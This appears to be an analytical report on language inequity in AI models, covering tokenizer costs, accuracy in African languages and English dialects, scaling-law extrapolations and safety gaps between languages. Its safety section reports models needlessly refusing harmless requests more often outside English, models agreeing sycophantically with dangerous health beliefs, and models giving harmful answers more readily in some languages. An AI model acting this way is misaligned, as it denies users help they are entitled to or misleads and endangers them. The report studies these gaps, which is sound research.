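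These figures compare tokens per word, and languages differ in how much they write as one word. "I love you" is one word in Zulu, *ngiyakuthanda*, but four in Sesotho, *ke a o rata*, because Zulu joins parts that Sesotho separates. If a tokenizer split each phrase into five tokens, the two would cost the same, but Zulu would have 5 tokens per word and Sesotho 1.25. Somide's method therefore probably exaggerates the extra cost for languages with long words. If an Amharic translation has 30% fewer words than the English original, it needs about 5.2 times as many tokens, not the 7.4 times that the per-word comparison suggests.

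The differences are still large in studies that go beyond Africa. CLEAR, a coalition that studies language equity in AI, compared 200 languages and found that one model needed up to 17 times as many tokens for some as for others, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Among the 20 most common languages online, the highest count was 1.5 to 5 times the lowest.

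The same report quotes an Indian investor on how a smaller effective context window affects an AI tutor. A good tutor has to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes and lessons, and this history soon fills the window in a language that needs many tokens. The teaching may then get worse even if the model knows the language well.

### How much of the token gap comes from the mixture

A tokenizer can encode a language in far fewer tokens if its builders give that language more of the vocabulary. Somide's results for five tokenizers show how much this varies. The last two columns give tokens per word compared with English.

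| Tokenizer | Entries in the vocabulary | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 2.55 | 9.68 |
| GPT-5 | 200,000 | 1.85 | 7.36 |
| Llama 4 | about 200,000 | 2.15 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| BLOOM | 250,000 | 1.36 | 6.37 |

BLOOM's training languages included Yoruba but not Amharic, and its tokenizer is the best of the five for Yoruba but poor for Amharic. GPT-5's tokenizer uses more than twice as many tokens per Amharic word as Llama 4's, although their vocabularies are about the same size, so vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation. Meta trained Llama 4 on ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3, and average tokens per word for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.3 times the English figure to 3.2 times. The vocabulary also grew, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional multilingual text.

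Some languages still need more tokens than others when tokenizers are trained on the same amount of text for each language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* reports this result from an experiment with about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Vocabulary size mattered, and so did the rules for splitting text before merging starts, which usually stop a token from crossing a space. Allowing tokens to cross spaces reduced the differences. Choosing the best vocabulary size for each language also reduced them, but giving every language the same larger vocabulary did not.

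A language can also benefit from text in related languages. Asturian, which has few speakers and comes from northern Spain, has no entry in the Common Crawl data that CLEAR used, but it needs relatively few tokens. CLEAR attributes this to its Latin script and to the text available in related languages such as Italian.

The tokenizer is also one reason that equal shares of training tokens contain different amounts of content in different languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a billion tokens hold about 820 million English words but only 111 million Amharic words. Amharic words often carry more meaning than English ones, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

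### Accuracy in African languages

Lundin (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's o1 and a DeepSeek model, on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions translated from English. The test covered five subjects in 16 African languages. In a poster on the study, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy was on average 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English.

Scores for individual African languages vary widely around that average. Somide collected published scores for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model in 2024, on three translated tests, AfriMMLU, AfriXNLI and AfriMGSM. AfriXNLI, an African version of XNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMGSM contains school mathematics problems. Random guessing would score about 25% on AfriMMLU, 33% on AfriXNLI and close to zero on AfriMGSM.

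| Language | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI | AfriMGSM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 76.8% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 67.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Sesotho | 65.8% | 71.8% | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Zulu | 68.0% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 56.8% | 71.8% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| Lingala | 60.8% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Twi | 41.8% | 55.8% | 27.2% | 41.6% |
| Wolof | 34.8% | 52.7% | 23.6% | 37.0% |

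GPT-4o solved three quarters of the mathematics problems in Swahili but fewer than a quarter in Wolof. Newer models probably do better in both languages.

### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

Researchers disagree about whether models answer less accurately in languages that need more tokens per word. Lundin and colleagues found this pattern for every model and subject they tested. Tokens per word explained 20% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, and each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 18 percentage points. Somide found almost no relationship across 15 languages, with a correlation of 0.04.

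The two results conflict less than they appear to. Somide's data cover only 15 languages, so they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.48 and 0.54. A relationship that explains 20% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of −0.45, just inside that range, while one that explains 50% corresponds to −0.71, well outside it. Somide's data are therefore good evidence against a strong relationship in GPT-4o, but not against a moderate one.

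The drop of 18 points per token doesn't hold for every model and language. Zulu has 1.1 more tokens per word than Hausa with GPT-5's tokenizer, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o's. At that rate, Zulu's AfriMMLU score would be about 20 points lower than Hausa's, but GPT-4o scored 68.0% in Zulu and 67.8% in Hausa. For Amharic, the same rate would give a score below zero.

A comparison of Zulu and Sesotho, which are related languages, shows little sign that complex word structure itself lowers accuracy. Zulu has 62% more tokens per word, largely because of how it joins words, but GPT-4o's average scores in the two languages differ by only 1.3 points.

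*TokLens* (2026) found that better tokenization goes with better performance across languages, but cautions that differences in pretraining data may explain part of the link. A language with plenty of text in the tokenizer's sample usually has plenty in the model's training data too, so its speakers could need fewer tokens and get better answers even if tokenization did not affect accuracy.

Lundin also argues that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. The computation for attention does quadruple when a text becomes twice as long, because attention compares each token with the others. But total training compute is usually estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so it only doubles. Quadrupling is a reasonable estimate only for texts so long that attention takes up most of the computation.

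### How much of the accuracy gap comes from the mixture

Swahili and Wolof both use the Latin script, and GPT-5's tokenizer splits them into similar numbers of tokens, 1.54 and 1.52 times the English figure. GPT-4o nevertheless scored 37 points higher in Swahili than in Wolof. Token counts can't explain that difference, so a shortage of Wolof training text is the most likely main cause. Somide reaches the same conclusion for African languages generally, but he did not measure training data, and OpenAI has not published how much of GPT-4o's training data is in each language.

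Researchers can count the text in open collections instead, but those counts are hard to compare. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that gives existing models further training in African languages, collected 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 0.99 billion of Amharic and 0.50 billion of Hausa. GPT-4o scored highest in Swahili, but it scored 10 points higher in Hausa than in Amharic, even though the Hausa count is about half as large. The Hausa count includes nothing from FineWeb2, which supplied 41% of the Amharic tokens, and tokenizers usually split Amharic into smaller pieces, which raises its count. The two languages may therefore have similar amounts of text.

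The best evidence that a language's share matters comes from models with known training data. When Conneau and colleagues trained on a larger corpus, accuracy in Swahili rose by about 10 percentage points. In BLOOM, the order of languages by total loss matched their order by share of training text. The mixture therefore probably causes a large part of the accuracy gap in commercial models, but these results don't show how much it contributes for any particular language.

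Problems with the tests account for some of the rest. GPT-4o scored 32.7% on AfriXNLI in Lingala, no better than guessing, although it answered 60.8% of the AfriMMLU questions correctly in that language. In Wolof, it did far worse on AfriMMLU than in Lingala but scored 52.7% on AfriXNLI. A bad translation or an unsuitable prompt more plausibly explains the Lingala score than an inability to understand the language. Without AfriXNLI, Lingala's average would be 51.4% instead of 45.2%.

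Small tests also produce unreliable scores. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a test with 250 questions will usually put it somewhere between 54% and 66%. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) tested two older models on samples of 50 to 500 AfriXNLI questions in 16 languages. Scores varied widely with small samples and became steadier at around 300 questions. For Wolof, one model's score was still unstable at 500.

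Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small samples make models look better than they are. This is doubtful, because random samples of any size give the right result on average. The pattern may come from drawing too few samples. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 37-point gap between Swahili and Wolof, but it could easily explain the difference between Zulu and Sesotho.

Later training can change accuracy without any change in the pretraining mixture. Lundin found that models trained to reason before answering outperformed other models in both high- and low-resource languages, and that the gaps between languages were smaller than in earlier generations. These models may also have had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

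### Dialects of English

More than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use Standard American English, according to *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests how well 17 models identify a dialect and respond to its speakers. It uses more than 50,000 conversations in nine dialects, with the same content in each dialect. To produce them, the researchers worked with native linguists on rules for rewriting American conversations in other varieties, covering differences in vocabulary, spelling and grammar.

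Even the leading models were around 70% accurate and scored below 40% on Canadian English. They often misclassified other dialects as American or British English.

A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the Canadian result, since Canada is a rich country where most people are online. Canadian English mixes American and British spellings, and a short message may contain nothing distinctive, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Most of them probably do little harm, since a Canadian whose English a model mistakes for American may get "color" instead of "colour" but can still get a correct answer.

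Mistakes matter more if they lead to stereotyped replies, a problem that Oh and colleagues also describe. Someone who writes "he running" may well want an answer in standard English, so a model that recognises a dialect shouldn't necessarily copy it. Oh and colleagues concluded that a model should leave up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features out of its replies.

This test is weak evidence about the effect of the data mixture. Web pages rarely carry dialect labels, so nobody knows each dialect's share of a commercial model's training data. The conversations are also rewritten from American ones, so they may differ from what speakers of these dialects would write. Oh and colleagues found that training on their conversations after pretraining can help, which suggests that developers can fix some of these problems without changing the pretraining mixture.

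### Countries and the use of AI

Comparisons between countries mostly measure the supply of text or how much people use AI, not how accurate the answers are. For example, the World Bank's August 2026 article on how well AI speaks different languages plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in that language. It concludes that models are often inaccurate where people most need information, but it includes no test of a model.

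*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. They were 8 times as high as in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as high as in upper-middle-income ones. Some of this gap reflects the popularity of other services, especially in China, but estimates covering several platforms still put AI use below 10% of working-age people in most countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

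Poor quality in local languages may be one reason. Mahler and colleagues list it among the barriers but do not measure its effect, and the other barriers could produce a large gap by themselves. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, and in 2023 less than 5% of the population had basic digital skills.

National figures also don't show which language people use. Someone in Senegal who writes to ChatGPT in French because it works badly in Wolof would still count as a user. To estimate how quality affects use, researchers could look for a model that suddenly improved in one language, then check whether use grew faster among speakers of that language than among people with similar incomes and internet access who speak other languages.

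## Gaps in safety between languages

A language model can be less safe in one language than in another. It may help with a harmful request that it would decline in English, refuse a harmless one that it would answer in English, or give false or misleading advice. Companies' separate moderation programs may also miss abuse or flag harmless text in some languages.

Models learn to decline harmful requests mainly through safety training, which is part of finetuning. In the best-documented commercial models, the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals now differ little between widely spoken languages. There is little evidence for less widely spoken languages, and most of it comes from weaker models.

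### Claude's results in seven languages

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results by language for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, and how often it refused a harmless request on a sensitive subject.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful answers | Opus 4.6, needless refusals | Mythos Preview, harmful answers | Mythos Preview, needless refusals |
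|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63% | 0.39% | 2.36% | 0.03% |
| French | 0.84% | 0.61% | 2.22% | 0.04% |
| Russian | 0.80% | 0.40% | 2.03% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 0.64% | 0.57% | 2.47% | 0.08% |
| Korean | 0.49% | 0.81% | 1.99% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.41% | 1.11% | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 0.29% | 1.09% | 2.10% | 0.05% |

Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers more than five times as often in English as in Arabic, but it refused harmless requests almost three times as often in Arabic. This looks like a difference in caution, because a model that simply understood Arabic less well would probably do worse on both measures. Anthropic also suggests in the earlier card for Opus 4.6 that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. On that card's version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed a more familiar pattern, giving harmful answers more often in Korean (2.91% of harmful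 requests) than in English (1.40%).

All seven languages have plenty of web text, so the results are weak evidence about Yoruba or Lao. The test is also easy for recent models. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic added a harder set of 140,000 prompts, but only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harmless requests in that set, compared with 0.04% of the English ones in the ordinary test. The ordinary test could easily have missed a similar problem in Hindi.

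Newer cards combine the seven languages into one figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests when the model runs without added instructions. The figure is 99.53% in the Claude app, where standing instructions include safety guidance. If each language had the same number of prompts, the lower figure could result from harmful answers to about 37% of requests in one language and none in the other six. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the combined figure cannot rule it out.

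The scores also don't form a reliable trend across cards, because Anthropic changed graders. The grader introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 catches more moderate violations, and Mythos Preview's pooled score fell from 97.84% to 97.23% after the switch.

### Other models and languages

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a multilingual set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score of 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the multilingual set than on the English one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since a quarter of the multilingual set is in English, the model's average score in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. Scores still varied far more between models than between languages, with English scores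 ranging from 0.20 to 1.00.

Small models can have clearer gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on 75 prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%) across five other languages, including Tagalog, Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba. With so few prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. Software translated the prompts and labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers.

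*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers in total. The share of answers rated safe varied by more than 17% between languages, and safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. The 12.8% figure may exaggerate the inconsistency. If agreement means that all 12 languages got the same judgement, a model's answers could receive the usual judgement for a prompt 84% of the time in each language, and agreement would still be only about 12%.

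### The joint test by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI safety bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. Singapore's institute led the work. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model out of its rules. Native speakers checked the translations. The institutes tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and labelled them A and B in the published results.

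Human annotators rated 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's as acceptable, averaged across languages. Results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of those in English. Chinese and Japanese also scored slightly below English, despite having plenty of text. Both models did worst on prompts designed to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to these only about half the time. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for model A and 14% for model B.

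The institutes also checked whether another language model could replace the human annotators. The model disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Chinese answers. In the most common type of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. The disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages, which is a reason to be careful with tests graded by a model, including *AIR-BENCH Live*.

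What counts as harmful can also depend on the country. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test misuse were no longer valid there. A safety rate for Cantonese therefore may not apply to Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong or Malaysia.

### How safety training carries over

Developers have done most safety training in English and a few other large languages. This training can still work in Bengali if pretraining has taught the model to represent Bengali and English sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. A model trained to decline a request for help with a burglary in English may then decline it in Bengali too. If the pretraining data included little Bengali text, the model may represent the Bengali request differently and fail to decline it.

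*The Language Barrier* (2024) tested this by comparing older models before and after safety training. Before safety training, the models went along with malicious requests in every language, so low-resource languages were no worse. The gap in harmful answers appeared only afterwards. Answers in low-resource languages were also less relevant, but that gap already existed after pretraining, and later training widened it.

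The gap in harmful answers may not come from safety training alone, because the pretraining mixture may determine how well that training works in each language. *The Language Barrier* suggests that both gaps come from a shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages, and found that multilingual pretraining may reduce them. Further training in a single language did not remove either gap.

*MPO* (2025) found a similar weakness in three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It translated 100 safety questions into several languages and measured how strongly each model favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one. The preference was much weaker in lower-resource languages, and its strength partly predicted how often the model gave harmful answers.

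Current Claude models fit this explanation. On the test in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2's scores in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are at least 99.2% of its English score. A model that performs this evenly across languages should be able to apply English safety training in most of them. But Anthropic may also have done safety training directly in those languages.

A cleaner experiment would apply the same safety training to models that differ only in their pretraining mixture. *The Language Barrier* comes closest to this design, but the models it studied are now old.

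### When weak language skills look like safety

A model that barely knows a language can't give a criminal much useful help in it. In one example from the joint test, a model was asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's parent. It replied in a mixture of Telugu and English that he was a film star, and much of the answer made no sense. Vij and colleagues found more such answers in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in higher-resource languages, and introduced a separate label for cases that the ordinary safety ratings did not fit. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* similarly left out a set of copyright prompts because they measured capability instead of safety.

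As a model gets better at a language, measured harm can rise even if the model refuses more harmful requests, because more of the answers it does give are usable. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests in a language, but only 25% of those answers are usable. It gives usable help with 10% of the requests. If its successor complies with only 20% but 90% of its answers are usable, that figure rises to 18%. A test that counts only refusals would miss this increase.

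When a model handles a language poorly, its garbled answers may hinder criminals, but they also deprive ordinary users of useful help, such as instructions for treating a burn.

### What safety training costs users

An unhelpful answer in Thai may come from excessive caution or from a weak grasp of Thai. To separate the two, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with counterparts that lacked their safety behaviour. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. There were 300 questions in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost in language L is

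Cost_L = P(the counterpart's answer is more helpful, in language L)

Cost_L − Cost_English measures how much more often the judge prefers the counterpart in language L than in English. If the judge preferred it for 40% of English questions and 48% of Korean ones, the difference would be 8 percentage points. A weak grasp of Korean affects both versions, so its effect should largely cancel out.

Most other languages had a higher cost than English, and the extra cost was generally larger in languages with fewer resources. Yoon and colleagues also measured how much safety training reduced harmful answers. In most non-English languages, it reduced them less than in English, and the cost was still higher. Qwen3 had a low cost in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. In Chinese, safety training reduced harmful answers almost as much as in English, but the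 cost was higher in most models.

Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three question sets. On the other two, the safety-trained models usually answered, but often with less detail or practical advice, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the loss. With 300 questions per language, a loss near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

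### False and misleading advice

A refusal test usually counts a wrong but polite answer as safe. GPT-4o did badly on exam questions in Wolof, so it presumably also made many mistakes on medical or legal questions in that language.

A model can also mislead by agreeing too readily. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing safety tests miss models that go along with a user's dangerous belief, such as that herbal tea can replace insulin. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found a related weakness in ChatGPT, which did much worse outside English at using common sense to recognize physical danger in text that did not sound violent. This was the hardest category in the paper's multilingual test.

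Models' manner also differs between languages. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, with more humour and affirmation. In English and Russian, it more often questioned assumptions and corrected details. Hindi speakers with a mistaken belief about their health might therefore get less pushback, but this does not show that the advice they receive is less accurate.

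### Moderation tools

Many services also use a guard model, a separate program that flags messages that break the rules. If it misses threats in Amharic, Amharic speakers get less protection, and if it flags harmless Amharic messages, they may be unable to post or get an answer.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, have reported coverage of 17 and 119 languages. Much of the multilingual data used to build such tools is machine-translated English safety data. Translation can teach a guard model what an English threat looks like in Amharic, but not which insults Amharic speakers use. The paper also cites a 28-language study in which models used as judges struggled with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites findings that English-centred guard models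 score much lower when researchers fully adapt the prompts to African languages.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some models flagged politically sensitive subjects too often and others failed to flag unsafe text.

A moderation model's published multilingual score may not measure how well it moderates. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers open models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages on translated exam questions and acknowledges that this test does not directly assess classification. A model could answer history questions well in Swahili and still fail to flag a threat written in Swahili.

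### Safety training in more languages

Adding safety training for other languages reduces harmful answers. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that Soteria, a method that adjusts a small part of a model separately for each language, reduced unsafe answers in high-, mid- and low-resource languages, with rates as low as 5% in Hindi for Qwen 2 and 1% in Tamil for a Mistral model. The low-resource languages tested were Bengali, Telugu and Tamil, which have far more text than most languages, so the method might work less well for languages with less text, such as Wolof.

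Needless caution seems harder to remove. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, whose developers emphasise multilingual support and safety training, gained fairly even protection across languages, but their answers still lost more helpfulness outside English. In Thai, the only non-English language in the study that Llama 3.3 officially supports, that model gained slightly more protection than in English but also lost slightly more helpfulness. A developer who tracks only harmful answers could therefore believe the gap has closed while users in other languages still get worse help.

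Safety research has not kept up with the number of languages that models now cover. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 publications, which found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. This does not mean that models are becoming less safe outside English, and Claude's results in seven languages suggest otherwise for those languages. The 2026 review also notes that earlier surveys put African languages into a general "low-resource" category. This grouping can lead readers to treat a good result in Tamil as evidence about Twi, even if nobody has tested Twi.

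## Whether gaps narrow or widen as models grow

Most of the evidence on accuracy, cost and safety comes from testing models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether the groups that are behind are catching up. Larger models make fewer errors for almost everyone, but the gaps between groups could still narrow or widen. In a controlled experiment on English, some regional varieties fell slightly further behind American English as training compute grew. Gaps between languages in the exam scores of one company's models have shrunk a great deal since 2024, though changes in how the company tests its models may explain part of that.

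### A law for the gap between two groups

Held and colleagues start from the usual assumption that a group's error falls as a power of F, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

error = α × F^(−β)

Here α sets the level of the error and β sets how fast it falls. They then divide the error of the group they are studying by the error of a baseline group, usually the one that current practice favours most. The result is the relative scaling law:

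G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

The constant γ is the ratio of the two groups' α values, and Δβ is the baseline group's β minus the other group's. If F is measured in multiples of the smallest training run, γ is the ratio between the groups' errors in that run. The sign of Δβ determines whether the gap narrows or widens, as in this invented example.

| Δβ | Ratio of errors in the smallest run | Ratio with 100 times the compute | Gap |
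|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 1.20 | 1.09 | narrows |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | persists |
| 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.32 | widens |

A test of one model gives only one value of G, so it can't show whether a group is catching up or falling behind.

To measure Δβ, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes, training the smaller models on more text and the larger ones on less, and used the best split to fit the law. The Common Pile contains only openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM Baseline is strictly filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with machine-written rephrasings. A trend that appears on all three is unlikely to be specific to one corpus.

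### School subjects converge

The first comparison was between groups of MMLU subjects, with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The table shows how far the other subjects were behind STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
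| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

Every gap narrowed, but how much depended on the corpus. With DCLM, the humanities subjects in MMLU were still 12% behind at the largest budget. These subjects include law and philosophy, and Held and colleagues point out that web crawls contain little sound writing on either, whereas the Common Pile has many public legal documents.

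Part of the convergence may come from how loss was measured. The prompt listed the answer options, and the loss measured how well the model predicted the full text of the correct one, together with its letter. This gave much smoother trends than scoring the letter alone, with scale explaining 61% of the variation in loss instead of 28%. But a model can also lower this loss by learning to repeat one of the listed options, which requires no knowledge of law or philosophy.

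### Some regional Englishes fall behind

To compare dialects, Held and colleagues used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words of speech and writing per variety. Loss fell for every variety as compute grew. The table shows how each variety's position relative to American English changed, with ranges covering the three training corpora.

| Variety | Change relative to American English per tenfold increase in compute |
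|---|---|
| Canada | gains 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Singapore | changes by 0.1% at most |
| Nigeria | loses 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | loses 0.5% to 0.9% |

These changes are small, but they can reverse the ranking of two varieties. In models trained on DCLM, the Canadian and Sri Lankan varieties swapped ranks at about 3 × 10^19 operations. A developer who looked only at small models could therefore have chosen the wrong variety to help.

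The direction of these trends is more reliable than the size of any one gap. On the Common Pile, Nigeria and Singapore started within one point of each other, and at 10^20 operations they were about 5% and 2% behind the United States. The paper reports that their lines crossed at 6 × 10^19 operations. These figures are inconsistent, because lines whose slopes differ by less than 1% per tenfold increase in compute can't cross and then move three points apart before compute doubles.

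Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster. Across ten varieties, the correlation between a variety's slope and its number of English-speaking internet users was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training corpus. A tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. The starting gaps showed no clear relationship with the number of speakers. This fits an idea Held and colleagues take from Rolf and colleagues, that a group's share of the data mainly affects how fast its error falls.

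However, the number of speakers online is only a proxy for the amount of text. Held and colleagues did not measure how much Nigerian or Canadian English their corpora contained, and their counts of internet users date from when linguists collected the test texts. Canadian English is also very close to American English, so a model could learn much of it from American pages. With only ten varieties, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. Using three corpora doesn't add much certainty, since all three comparisons use the same ten varieties and speaker counts.

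### Larger models and longer training

More training compute can mean a larger model, more text or both. Held and colleagues varied each separately. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of training tokens fixed widened the gaps between varieties much as before. When they trained a model of fixed size on more tokens, performance on all varieties improved at almost the same rate.

The study concludes that model size drives the shift. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a larger model uses its extra capacity to learn finer details of the varieties it sees most often, while more text helps a small model learn the grammar and vocabulary that all varieties share. The evidence on the effect of more text is thin because it comes from a model with only 40 million parameters, which may have been too small to learn what distinguishes Nigerian English however long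 it trained. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the fixed number of tokens in the model-size test, 10 billion in one place and about 500 million in another.

If the conclusion is right, a developer who trains a modest model on a very large amount of text would widen the gap less than one who uses the same computing budget to train a huge model on less text.

### Extending the Nigerian trend to 10^26 operations

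The largest budget in the study, 10^20 operations, is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. A budget of 10^26 operations could train one with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. If the Nigerian trend continued over those six tenfold increases, the ratio of Nigerian to American loss would grow by a factor between

1.003^6 = 1.018 and 1.008^6 = 1.049

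This adds about 2 to 5 points to the gap. On the Common Pile, where Nigerian English was already about 5% behind, the total gap would be roughly 7% to 10%.

How developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters. If they increase both equally, a millionfold increase in compute means a model 1,000 times larger. A model only 100 times larger, trained on 10,000 times as much text, would use the same compute. If only model size affects the gap, the additional gap for this smaller model would be about 1 to 3 points.

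All of these estimates are unreliable, because the data cover only two tenfold increases in compute and the extrapolation adds six more. For example, with Nemotron-CC, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 in STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 in the humanities, so the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, and Δβ was about −0.048. At 10^26 operations, the same law predicts that humanities loss would be only 53% of STEM loss. Nothing suggests that models will become that much better at the humanities than at STEM. The gap will much more likely level off near zero, and the trend for Nigerian English could level off too.

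The law also leaves out the floor below which loss cannot fall. Suppose the loss on American English falls from 1.00 to 0.80 bits per byte over the two tenfold increases, while the loss on Nigerian English stays exactly 0.04 higher. The ratio rises from 1.04 to 1.05, or about 0.5% per tenfold increase, which is within the range that Held and colleagues found for Nigeria. The constant difference could arise if the Nigerian texts contain more names and other details that no model could predict. In that case, the rising ratio would not mean that models were learning Nigerian English more slowly. If American loss could never fall below 0.60, the ratio would never exceed 1.07.

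Commercial developers also change the data between versions and finetune their models, which could narrow or widen the gap. Held and colleagues describe their law as an empirical diagnostic and suggest testing whether more data for a variety can reverse its trend. Their result is good evidence that making models larger doesn't automatically help every group equally, but we can't infer much from it about how large the Nigerian gap is in current models.

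### Why gaps between languages could shrink

Experiments on multiple languages give some reason for optimism. Longpre and colleagues found that languages sharing a model reduce one another's performance less as the model grows. Their law for adding languages implies that a model 100 times larger would have about an eighth of this penalty. Small languages may not gain the most, however, because multilingual training hurt English more than the other languages they compared. English could therefore recover more than Hindi as models grow.

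The single-language models also improved along nearly parallel curves, so Δβ is close to zero. When the curves are parallel, the ratio between two languages' losses stays the same, but the difference shrinks as both losses fall.

In the earlier example of a trillion tokens split 98% to 2% between two languages, the penalty for limited text is 0.086 for the larger language and 0.356 for the smaller. With 100 times as much text in both languages, the penalties fall to 0.016 and 0.066. The smaller language still has about four times the penalty, but the difference has fallen from 0.27 to 0.05 without any change in the mixture.

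This works only while there is new text to add. Once the Hindi and Swahili models had been trained on the same text many times, their curves bent away from the other models' curves.

A calculation shows how much this could matter, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and the 770 million Swahili tokens in Longpre and colleagues' corpus. It again assumes that the repetition constant λ is 0.1. Each model trains on only one language, with 20 tokens per parameter.

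| | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English, avoidable loss | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Swahili, avoidable loss | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Both models improve, but the gap between them widens by either measure. Repeating the Swahili text, however many times, can't add more than the equivalent of 8.5 billion fresh tokens, so a penalty of 0.49 would remain even in an infinitely large model.

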